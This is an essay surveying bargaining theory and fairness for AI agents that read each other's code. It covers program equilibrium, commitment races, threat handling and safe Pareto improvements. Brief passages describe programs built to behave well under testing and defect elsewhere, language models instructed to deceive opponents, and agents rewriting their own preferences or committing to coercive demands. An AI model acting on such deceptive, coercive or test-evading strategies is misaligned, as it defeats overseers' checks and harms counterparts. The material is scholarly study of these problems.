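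A self-interested agent has reason to follow an established norm because doing so is already its best reply to everyone else. This answers a question Gauthier found difficult, without revising the usual account of rationality. But a norm that gave nine tenths of the gains to whichever party had the older software would be just as stable once everyone expected it. A norm can even be stable when another would be better for everyone. If two hunters can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag, they may keep hunting hares even though both would prefer to share a stag.

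*Game Theory and Ethics* warns that the evolutionary approach explains norms better than it justifies them, since the same kind of explanation has been offered for status distinctions based on race. The article makes a partial exception for Binmore's work, which it describes as the only attempt to combine the evolutionary approach with the older idea of a social contract. Either way, the approach counts against the claim that fairness was solved in 1953, because it gives no reason to expect every population to settle on the same division.

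### Does it matter how well off each party is?

The arguments so far have mostly been about the disagreement point, but the critic in the 2009 thread who wanted fairness to depend on well-being was attacking Nash's invariance condition. If utilities measured well-being, multiplying B's by ten would mean that B got ten times as much good out of every hour on the machine, and it would be strange if a fair rule still gave the same result.

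The critic also argued that economists had mistaken the practical difficulty of comparing people's well-being for an impossibility. We do make such comparisons, the critic said, since a speck of dust in one person's eye is obviously less bad than another person being tortured. Another participant replied that this compares happiness, which is a state someone is in, whereas utility only orders outcomes. I think both are right. The example shows that some comparisons of well-being make sense, but it doesn't show how to derive them from the utilities in Nash's theory.

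The main reply in the thread is that preferences are enough to predict how a partner will behave. That explains why a purely instrumental agent would ignore well-being, but it doesn't show that the resulting division is fair, any more than a landlord's indifference to a tenant's hardship shows that the rent is fair.

*Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes a simpler case, drawn from the economist John Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory. Two parties have to allocate a prize they can't divide, which is worth one dollar if the first party wins and ten dollars if the second does. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both recommend a fair coin toss, exactly as they would if the prize were a dollar for either party. Someone might still defend the coin toss, but the utilities leave out the difference in dollar value, which most people would want to discuss first.

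For artificial agents, the comparison is often easier because they act on someone's behalf. Suppose A schedules ambulances and B sorts holiday photographs. With the utilities used so far, Nash's rule gives ambulance scheduling two thirds of the computing time. If the programs swapped jobs but kept their attitudes to risk, ambulance scheduling would get one third. Anyone who objects to this can compare how much the computing time benefits the people each program serves, without knowing whether either program has any well-being.

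If the programs act for nobody, what there is to compare is much less clear. Rescaling each program's utility to run from 0 to 1 gives a common unit, but only by assuming that their best outcomes are equally good and their worst equally bad. Adding a terrible outcome to one program's list would change how the two utilities compare, even if that outcome had nothing to do with the deal. Comparing the programs' actual states would require knowing whether they have experiences. If only one does, a rule based on well-being would give the other nothing for its own sake, even if both bargain equally well.

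Fairness can be judged without comparing well-being by checking whether an allocation is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer what someone else got. This test requires only each party's own preferences and the physical shares, which Nash's model leaves out. Since A and B both want more computing time, the only efficient envy-free division is an even split, whatever units their utilities use. When there are several goods, the parties can trade from equal budgets in a competitive market, which gives an envy-free and efficient allocation under standard conditions.

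But an even split ignores the ambulances. When the parties also have to produce what they divide, and some are more skilled than others, there may be no division that is both efficient and free of envy.

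## What changes when the parties are programs that can read and rewrite code?

A and B need some way to enforce whichever division they consider fair. Nash assumed that agreements are binding. Programs that can read each other's code may not need a contract or a court, because each can make its behavior depend on the other's code.

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

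Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both players submit this program: cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, otherwise defect. The texts match, so both players get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because the best reply to a program that always defects is to defect.

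### Cooperating without identical code

Comparing texts is a fragile way to recognize a partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that programs that cooperate only when their texts match will defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other is in Python, even if both follow the same policy. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems. Each system may need code for its own fund's causes, which would prevent the two programs from being identical.

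Alternatively, a program can look for a proof of what the other program will do. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to some length limit. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

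Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their limit on proof length is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem is that a proof system can prove P if it can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Let P be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If there is a short enough proof of P, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this from the code, so it can prove P, and both copies cooperate. Because proof lengths are limited, the argument needs a bounded version of the theorem.

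Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of one program produces the other. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot can't find a proof of that within its limit. With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0.

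Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed running the other program instead of proving things about it. If two programs each start by running the other, they never finish. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its action. When two copies meet, they simulate each other in a chain that lasts 100 runs on average. Eventually one run cooperates without simulating, and all the runs waiting for it then cooperate too. A program that always defects meets cooperation only 1 percent of the time, so it averages 1.03 instead of 3.

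Simulation also works on programs that are too opaque to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. A third method is to have a language model read the code and judge what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time when the class names and comments were missing, and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. In a separate experiment, models wrote programs for repeated games after seeing the opponent's previous program. Models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

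In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced code with short documents in ordinary English. A language model read two players' documents and decided whether the first would split a sum equally with the second or keep it all. Of the nine strategies, the one that scored highest shares only with those who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. The payoffs favored this result, because receiving one share made up for giving about five. The players also never had to agree on a division, since the only alternative to taking everything was an equal split.

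All three methods depend on how much a program can learn about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to their opponent, such as one that behaves well in every test and defects elsewhere. If both players can do this and neither randomizes, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when given more information about each other.

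### Every acceptable deal becomes stable

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is only one of the outcomes that code-reading can support. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result about the whole range of payoffs that equilibria can produce. For two parties with a shared source of random numbers, every feasible outcome that gives each party at least its maximin value can be a program equilibrium. (Tennenholtz's own version covers outcomes the parties can reach by randomizing separately. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits the extension to coordinated randomization to Kalai and colleagues.)

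The proof uses the text-matching program again. The parties choose any outcome that meets the condition and write a program that assigns each of them its part. If the other party submits a different text, the program switches to a strategy that holds that party to its maximin value. Neither party can gain by submitting a different text, because the agreed outcome already gives each at least its maximin value.

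The condition rules out very little. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's maximin value is 1. Suppose the agreed program has player 2 always cooperate and player 1 defect half the time. Player 1 then averages 3.5 and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting anything else, so this lopsided arrangement is as stable as full cooperation.

In the computing-time example, neither A nor B can guarantee itself anything, so both maximin values are 0. Programs that give A 0.99 of the time form an equilibrium, and so do programs that give A two thirds, or even ones that leave the machine idle half the time. Reading each other's code therefore lets the programs enforce an agreement but doesn't determine which one. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the same difficulty in repeated games, where the folk theorem implies a vast number of equilibria to choose from.

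The way programs recognize each other can also limit which agreements they enforce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that programs that simulate each other can achieve any feasible payoffs strictly above the players' minimum if they share a source of random numbers. Without one, they cannot reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria. This narrows the range of enforceable agreements for technical reasons unrelated to fairness.

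### Rewriting one's own preferences

If the parties use Nash's rule to choose a division, a program that can rewrite itself can get a larger share by making itself less averse to risk. Suppose A's utility from a share x is x^a and B's utility from the rest is (1 − x)^b. Nash's rule then gives A the share a/(a + b) and B the share b/(a + b). (The logarithm of the product of their utilities, a·log x + b·log(1 − x), has a slope of zero where a/x = b/(1 − x).) Each party's share increases with its own exponent, whatever the other's exponent is, and a larger exponent means less aversion to risk.

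In the original example, a is 1, b is 1/2 and B gets a third of the time. If B rewrites its utility function so that b is 1, it gets half the time. By its original utility function, B's utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707. The rewritten program still prefers more time to less, so B loses nothing in this negotiation. The change might harm B later by leading it to accept gambles that it would once have refused.

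If neither exponent can exceed 1, each party does best to raise its own to 1 whatever the other does, and they split the time equally. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows the same result for bargainers who can misreport their preferences. Each claims to be as little averse to risk as the rules allow, and they divide a single good equally. Reading the code might expose a program that lies about its preferences, but it doesn't protect against one that has really changed them.

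The limit of 1 is not entirely arbitrary. If B's exponent is 1 and A's is higher, A prefers a coin toss for the whole unit to an equal split, and B is indifferent between them. If lotteries are possible, Nash's rule then selects the coin toss, which gives A half the unit on average, the same as if its exponent were 1. The equal split depends on both parties having the same limit. If A's exponent is 1 and B can't raise its own above 0.8, A gets 0.56 of the unit.

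Switching to another bargaining rule doesn't necessarily help. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires x^a = (1 − x)^b in this example, so A's share again rises with a. B can raise its share from 0.382 to 0.5 by making the same change as before. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, finds that when there are several goods to divide, misreporting under either rule can lead to the allocation that a competitive market would produce if both parties had equal incomes. This is the kind of envy-free allocation described earlier, so manipulation doesn't always make the result less fair.

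### Building the manipulation into the rule

In the 2009 thread, Wei Dai suggested removing the incentive to self-modify by having the bargaining rule make the changes for the players. The new rule would first work out how each player would want to change its utility function, then apply the original rule to the changed functions. Economists use the same idea, called the revelation principle, to turn a procedure that people manipulate into one in which they can report honestly.

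In the computing-time example, the new rule sets both exponents to 1 and always divides the time equally. Dai acknowledged that such a rule might lose some of the original rule's attractive properties, but argued that the original never really had them if the players can modify themselves.

Unlike Nash's rule, it doesn't depend on how risk-averse each party is, which was Nash's measure of how badly a party wants something. It also requires information about the physical shares, which Nash's rule doesn't use.

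Another participant replied that how one player would want to change may depend on how the other changes. The reply mentioned the economist Thomas Schelling's work on "strategic moves", in which a player gains by making some outcomes worse for itself. Suppose A and B can't use lotteries, and A rewrites itself so that any share below 0.9 is worth no more to it than an idle machine. Nash's rule then gives A 0.9, because the product of the gains is zero at any smaller share. But B can set its own threshold, and if the two thresholds add up to more than one, no division benefits both. This is essentially the game of secret demands again, which has many equilibria. Dai's rule would have to select one of them before it could return a division.

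### The race to commit first

A program that treats every share below 0.9 as worthless has committed to demanding at least 0.9. Whether this works depends on how the other program reacts, as the game of Chicken shows. Suppose each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5.

If B's program predicts what A will do and chooses the best reply, A should submit a program that visibly never swerves. B then swerves and gets −1, its maximin value. This is a program equilibrium, since B can't do better against A's program and A already has its best outcome.

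*Modal Chicken*, a LessWrong post, describes a proof-based version of this contest. CarefulBot drives straight only if it can prove that the other driver will swerve, so it swerves against NerveBot, which never swerves and crashes when it meets another NerveBot. AstuteBot, designed to take account of what the other program can prove about it, beats CarefulBot but still swerves against NerveBot, although the author wasn't sure that all the proofs were correct.

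Committing first is generally an advantage against an opponent that only responds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a player who can commit to a strategy, including a random mixture, before the other chooses does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. But this assumes that the other player hasn't also made a commitment.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger for agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents give in to commitments they already know about, so each wants to commit before it learns about the other's. The order depends on how much each agent has worked out about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. Thinking longer would usually lead to a better commitment, but it also gives an agent more time to discover a reason to yield.

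Cooperation between programs depends on the ability to make commitments, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the same ability makes coercion more effective. Ransomware, for instance, works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues showing that simulation can also make players worse off by allowing new threats.

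Changing how programs reveal their code might stop one program from forcing another to learn about a commitment it never agreed to. In a LessWrong discussion of "Freaky Fairness", a program for games with any number of players, one commenter imagined a trusted device that confirms program A's code only if A and program B both submit the same text for it. The device would protect B only if B had no other way to find out what A had done.

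### Refusing to reward commitments

On another view, B's mistake in Chicken was to treat A's program as fixed. A chose that program because it expected B to swerve. If B's policy had made A's commitment unprofitable, A would have had no reason to make it.

B doesn't have to crash every time. Suppose both drivers regard a coin toss to decide who swerves as fair, which gives each an average of 2. If B drives straight at a committed opponent with probability p, that opponent gets an average of

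5(1 − p) − 100p = 5 − 105p.

This is below 2 if p is more than about 0.029. So if B refuses to swerve 3 percent of the time, A does better by accepting the coin toss, as long as A knows B's policy before choosing its own. Another LessWrong post, *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, defends this kind of policy and argues that capable agents would therefore rarely threaten each other or enter commitment races.

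The proviso matters because B's policy is also a commitment. One commenter on the post objected that the party making a threat and its target face the same decision. Each wants to commit to its policy whatever the other does, so that the target gains nothing by refusing or the threatener gains nothing by threatening. If A expects B to refuse, A's best reply is to make no threats, but if B expects A never to back down, B's best reply is to give in. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the argument for refusing doesn't show which one the programs will reach. Targets might do better by cooperating with each other, but the commenter expected other factors to favor those who make threats.

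An agent also has to recognize which commitments to refuse. Any sensible driver swerves for a falling boulder, so an agent could gain by making itself look like one. Defenders of the policy reply that B should swerve for natural boulders but not for an agent that turned itself into a boulder because it expected B to swerve. To follow this advice, B has to know why the other program is the way it is, which its current code may not show. According to the same discussion, deriving the recommended behavior from a formal decision theory is still an open problem.

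*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, claimed that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by another agent's commitments by making its own before simulating that agent. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made the more modest claim that the method might still keep a conflict from becoming a disaster if both sides commit and their demands overlap slightly. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving either worse off, have a similar aim.

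Even two agents that want only a fair share could end up in such a conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems have each committed to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the computing-time example, A could insist on the 0.667 that Nash's rule gives it, while B refuses to let A have more than 0.618. Their demands overlap by less than a twentieth of the unit, but the machine stands idle if neither gives way.

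## What should an agent do when the other has a different idea of fairness?

If A and B insist on different rules and the machine sits idle, each loses far more than the small share they disagree about. But if B gives way whenever A sincerely believes in another rule, A has a reason to believe in whichever rule gives it the most. B needs a policy that wastes little when the disagreement is honest and doesn't let A gain by inventing one.

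Yudkowsky (2013) suggested such a policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), which player 1 considers fair, and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). Player 1 should refuse an offer of (9, 14) from player 2, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise anyone who can read its code will offer it nothing better.

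Suppose player 2 honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. (These payoffs don't quite allow 13 for player 2 when player 1 gets 11, but that doesn't affect the argument.) Accepting (11, 13) would still reward player 2 for holding a belief that favors itself. But player 1 can safely accept (10, 11). Player 2 then gets less than the 12 it would get by agreeing with player 1, so it doesn't profit from the disagreement. Both players still get more than 8. Player 2 can accept for the same reason, because player 1 gets less than the 11 that player 2 considers fair.

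As a general rule, an agent should accept less than it considers its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than the first agent considers fair. Yudkowsky imagined each agent preparing a list of acceptable outcomes that starts at its own fair point and gets worse for both, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The list should end well before the no-agreement outcome.

Suppose two players have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Player 1 thinks 50 each is fair, and player 2 thinks it should get 60 and player 1 should get 40. Player 1 accepts less than 50 only if player 2 falls short of 50 by at least half as much. Player 2 applies the same rule to its own split of 60 and 40. The best outcome that both accept is 30 for player 1 and 40 for player 2, which wastes 30 units. If each requires the other to fall short by only a tenth as much, instead of half, they get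 about 39 and 49 and waste about 12. Either way, player 2 gets less than the 50 it would have got by accepting an equal split.

The penalty must also leave the other party worse off after it has used its alternatives. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize the buyer if another seller will supply the other half on the same terms.

All of this requires a fair outcome to start from. Yudkowsky didn't supply one and instead asked readers to assume a "magical" solution. When a commenter objected that nobody can compare 12 units of one agent's utility with 12 of another's, he answered that the post was only about how to implement a fair solution if we had one. He hoped a good implementation would help us find one.

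Another commenter proposed Nash's product as the common standard, calling it the only reasonable function that doesn't depend on the units of utility. But Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule doesn't depend on them either. The policy also protects unreasonable standards. If player 1 is convinced that it deserves 90 of the 100 units and player 2 knows this, player 2 does best by settling for 10.

### Refusing at random

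Often no slightly wasteful deal is available, and one party can only accept or refuse what the other proposes. The responder can then create the waste by refusing unfair proposals at random some of the time. Suppose the two are dividing 100 units, the responder considers 50 each fair, and the proposer claims 60. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer averages just under 60 × 5/6 = 50, slightly less than it would have got by claiming 50. The responder averages just under 40 × 5/6, or about 33, and about 17 units are lost on average.

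| Proposer's claim | Accept with probability just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | (always accept) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.833 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 0.714 | 50 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 0.625 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 0.556 | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

Refusing all unfair offers would deter the same claims, but the responder would get nothing whenever a proposer made an unfair offer anyway.

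If disagreement gives the proposer d instead of 0, the acceptance probability must be just under (f − d)/(c − d), where f is the proposer's fair payoff and c is what it claims. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post came close to this rule by proposing accepting (11, 13) with a probability of exactly 80 percent, which gives player 2 an average of 12 and player 1 an average of 10.4. Someone replied that this was "exploitable", because player 2 loses nothing by making the skewed claim while player 1 does worse. Accepting slightly less often fixes this. Yudkowsky later used the corrected rule in a work of fiction, where the acceptance probability falls a little further below the break-even point as the claim gets more extreme.

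Under this rule, A and B lose fairly little by disagreeing. If A proposes Nash's division, A would get a utility of 0.667 where B thinks 0.618 is fair, so B accepts with a probability just under 0.618/0.667, or about 0.93. If B proposes Kalai and Smorodinsky's division, B would get 0.618 where A thinks 0.577 is fair, so A also accepts about 93 percent of the time. The machine stands idle in about 7 percent of such negotiations.

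The LessWrong post on giving in to threats applies to blackmail the same calculation that gave the 3 percent chance of a crash in Chicken. How often a victim can give in without making the threat profitable depends on what it costs to carry out. Suppose that Bob's button from earlier, which costs Alice $100 unless she pays him $10, also costs him $2 to press. Alice thinks he deserves nothing. If she pays with probability p, he averages 10p − 2(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1/6, so she can pay almost one time in six. If pressing the button costs Bob nothing, any chance of payment rewards him, and she has to refuse every time. If she doesn't know what it costs him, she should refuse or pay so rarely that she is sure he loses by threatening her.

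But if Bob has misjudged her policy and committed himself already, she loses $100 about five times out of six.

### Giving each party what the other thinks is fair

Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful variant in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each player states a division it considers fair, and each then receives what the other assigned to it. If player 1 states 60 for itself and 40 for player 2, while player 2 states 50 each, player 1 gets 50 and player 2 gets 40, so only 10 units are lost. Player 2 gets 40 instead of the 33 it would get under random refusal, and player 1 still can't gain by claiming more than player 2 considers fair.

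But player 1's statement no longer affects its own payoff. Player 1 could state 100 for itself and nothing for player 2, and would still get 50. A commenter used the name "pirates", after a well-known puzzle, for agents that choose the worst outcome for the other party when their own payoff is the same either way. An ordinary selfish agent is indifferent to player 2's payoff, so a slight grudge or an error could decide the outcome. It could also demand something in return for a generous statement. Armstrong acknowledged that his method left room for this kind of blackmail.

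Yudkowsky worried about a population in which a few agents are easy to exploit. Suppose one partner in a hundred will settle for 40 units. Under Armstrong's rule, an agent that claims 60 loses nothing against the other ninety-nine and gains 10 against that one, so everybody has a reason to claim 60. When two agents that claim 60 meet, each gets only 40. A small penalty prevents this. In the earlier example, where each player required the other's shortfall to be a tenth of its own, player 2 lost about 1.1 units by claiming 60 against a partner who believed in equal shares, which outweighs a one percent chance of gaining 10.

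As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the result of Yudkowsky's method approaches Armstrong's 50 and 40. Agents that trust each other's code can therefore use very small penalties. I think the objection about pirates is a decisive reason not to remove the penalty entirely.

### Fair sets

Even if both parties follow Yudkowsky's rule, their lists might have no outcome in common. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a condition that guarantees a common outcome for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in all their fair sets.

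The condition is that each player must have some response, whatever the others do, that leaves it unexploited by its own standard. These responses must also form a convex set and change without sudden jumps as the others' behavior changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used to prove that equilibria exist, then implies that at least one combination of actions is acceptable to everyone. A player who insists on 60 units fails the condition because it has no acceptable response to a player who refuses, but it can meet the condition if it also counts mutual refusal as unexploited.

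In Garrabrant's main example, two players choose how often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where both get 1 from full cooperation and 0 from full defection. Each thinks it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it requires the other's payoff to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. If both get u, then u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), so u is about 0.77. Both cooperate about 77 percent of the time, and because each holds a standard that favors itself, each loses nearly a quarter of what full cooperation would have given it.

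If the standards are too lenient, the result isn't unique. A player who always cooperates and considers that fair will accept anything its partner does. If the partner objects only to getting less than the first player, every level of cooperation by the partner is acceptable to both and Pareto optimal, so the method has to choose one arbitrarily.

### Agents trained on different norms

These proposals assume that each agent can tell whether the other honestly disagrees with it or is trying to exploit it. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when learning agents can't tell the difference. They considered developers who train systems separately, each with its own measure of a good joint outcome, and then let the systems interact.

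In one of their games, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and tossing a coin between them gives (3, 1.5) on average, which maximizes Nash's product. An agent trained for the largest total and one trained for equality will therefore keep choosing different composers, so both will get nothing.

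The researchers trained agents with two algorithms on four repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, agents still cooperated when they met partners from separate training runs. In the Bach or Stravinsky game and a coin game with unequal benefits, performance dropped slightly when both agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones. Always collecting coins together in that second coin game gave the players the largest total payoff but favored one of them. An agent trained to reduce inequality sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a coin alone, which an agent trained to maximize the total could mistake for cheating and punish.

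To reduce such failures, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent several acceptable standards of fairness. When the other player seemed to be following a different standard, the agent picked another at random from its own set, and it punished only behavior that fit none of them. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had no standard in common. But stubborn partners can exploit flexible agents. An agent that accepted either the largest total payoff or equality always ended up with equality against a partner that accepted only equality.

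The agents were lookup tables and small neural networks that had access to each other's rewards, so the experiments are weak evidence about today's language models. But the conflict between being flexible and being hard to exploit doesn't depend on how the agents are built. Jesse Clifton, one of the researchers, later worked on an approach that doesn't require the parties to share any standard of fairness.

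### Making disagreement less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would have done without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. If both insist on annexing it, they go to war.

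Suppose the desert is worth 10 to either country, a war would do 7 worth of damage to each, and Aliceland would win with a probability of 0.6. War is then worth 6 − 7 = −1 to Aliceland and 4 − 7 = −3 to Bobbesia. The countries could agree to replace any war with a lottery that gives Aliceland the desert with the same probability of 0.6. Nobody fights, so the countries get 6 and 4 on average. Single combat between champions may be a historical precedent.

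The lottery is a safe improvement only if the countries make the same demands as they would without it. Without the lottery, Bobbesia might have backed down to avoid a war, leaving Aliceland with the full 10. With the lottery, Bobbesia gets 4 by insisting and 0 by backing down, so it insists, and Aliceland's payoff falls from 10 to 6. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, representatives bargain for the countries and act on changed payoffs. If the representatives treat the lottery as if it were as bad as war, they have no reason to become more aggressive.

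*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede completely, giving payoffs of (8, 0). Player 2 always does better by swerving, so normally has no reason to concede. In the new arrangement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both have committed to act on the combination as follows.

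| What the players write | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) | Both really dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 dares | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

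Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, and no player does worse in any of the four cases. Because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, each player faces the same choice as in the original game and should write what it would have done there.

The players could avoid the 5/12 chance of a real crash by agreeing on (4, 4), but each might refuse because it expects to win the original game by daring, which would give it 5. The new arrangement doesn't require them to agree on who would have won. Clashing has to remain unpleasant, because otherwise both players would dare more often.

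The argument assumes that players ignore options that are always worse for them and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is less likely to hold for agents that learned their behavior from examples, since they might react to a written threat differently from a real one.

An agent can also try to redirect threats by adopting a surrogate goal, a new goal it cares about only so that others will threaten it instead of something valuable. Suppose B threatens to corrupt A's files, which would lower B's own utility by 0.1. A could start caring as much about losing a worthless dummy file as about losing the real ones. If destroying the dummy would lower B's utility slightly less, and A is just as likely to give in, B does better to threaten the dummy. If the talks then fail and B carries out the threat, A loses nothing it originally valued.

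### When would each party agree to this?

An arrangement that makes everyone better off can still fail if one party expects to lose bargaining power by joining it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for programs that read each other's code.

In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 gives the people they represent (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both people get 0. Each assistant may insist on its favorite slot because it expects the other to give way. To limit the damage, each can use a renegotiation program. It first works out what would happen if both assistants bargained as originally intended. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise,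 they keep the original result. Here, both could propose slot 3.

Each party has reason to use a program that is willing to renegotiate if it is certain that the others won't punish it for that willingness. A partner that doesn't renegotiate will then treat it as it would have otherwise, and renegotiating with a partner that does can only improve its outcome.

But the two programs might propose different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. A shared selection rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The first assistant can accept (3, 1) and any outcome that is no better for either party, while the second does the same with (1, 3). The best outcome that the sets share is (1, 1).

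In general, this method guarantees each party at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. An agent can safely offer this much because the other party could have had at least as much by giving in completely, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. This is close to Yudkowsky's principle but doesn't require the parties to agree on a fair point.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. The parties must submit their programs independently and be able to read each other's exactly. They must be certain that nobody will respond to the extra offers by withdrawing others they would have preferred. The sets must be able to depend on the partner's program, so that a party doesn't settle for (1, 1) with someone who would have accepted (3, 1). If the selection rule gets extra options that are at least as good for both parties as its current choice, its new choice must not leave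 either worse off.

The value of the guarantee varies with the game. In the earlier game of Chicken, where each driver loses 100 in a crash, it limits each driver's loss to 1. For Aliceland and Bobbesia, it guarantees each side at least 0, which is better than war but much less than the 6 and 4 from the lottery. In the computing-time example, it adds nothing, because one efficient outcome gives A no time and another gives B none, so each is guaranteed only what it would get if the machine sat idle. The researchers also proved that the bound can't be raised in general, because parties can always have beliefs under which they fail to improve on it.

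### What remains unresolved

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the choice among improvements as one of the open problems for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. In the scheduling example, once each assistant has secured 1, they can still fail to agree on how to divide the rest. Each might propose an improvement that favors itself and reject the other's.

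Safe improvements could also encourage riskier demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. An agent that expects a simulated war instead of a real one may ask for more from the start. Its partner will want assurance against this, but researchers haven't settled what to require. One option is to require that the agent make the same demand whether or not its partner joins the arrangement. An agent that always demands 60 percent meets this requirement, even if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known in advance that its partner wouldn't join. In that case, the prospect of a safe improvement has still made it more aggressive.

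Some of the assumptions behind the 2024 guarantee may also be too strong. Real agents may commit at different times, and one that commits early may influence the others. Agents may not be able to check how a partner would have behaved in other circumstances. They may bargain harder against anyone known to use safe improvements, without looking at the details of that agent's program. DiGiovanni also reports that under the published method, a partner has little to lose by pushing harder, because a program can offer its fallback outcome even to a partner that has become more aggressive. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but he hadn't yet confirmed it formally.

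Oesterheld raised the more basic question of why agents should compare an improvement only with their original way of bargaining. If they can rethink how they bargain, they might prefer something other than the original or the improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to address this by allowing any original program, but their results then depend on assumptions about the agents' beliefs.

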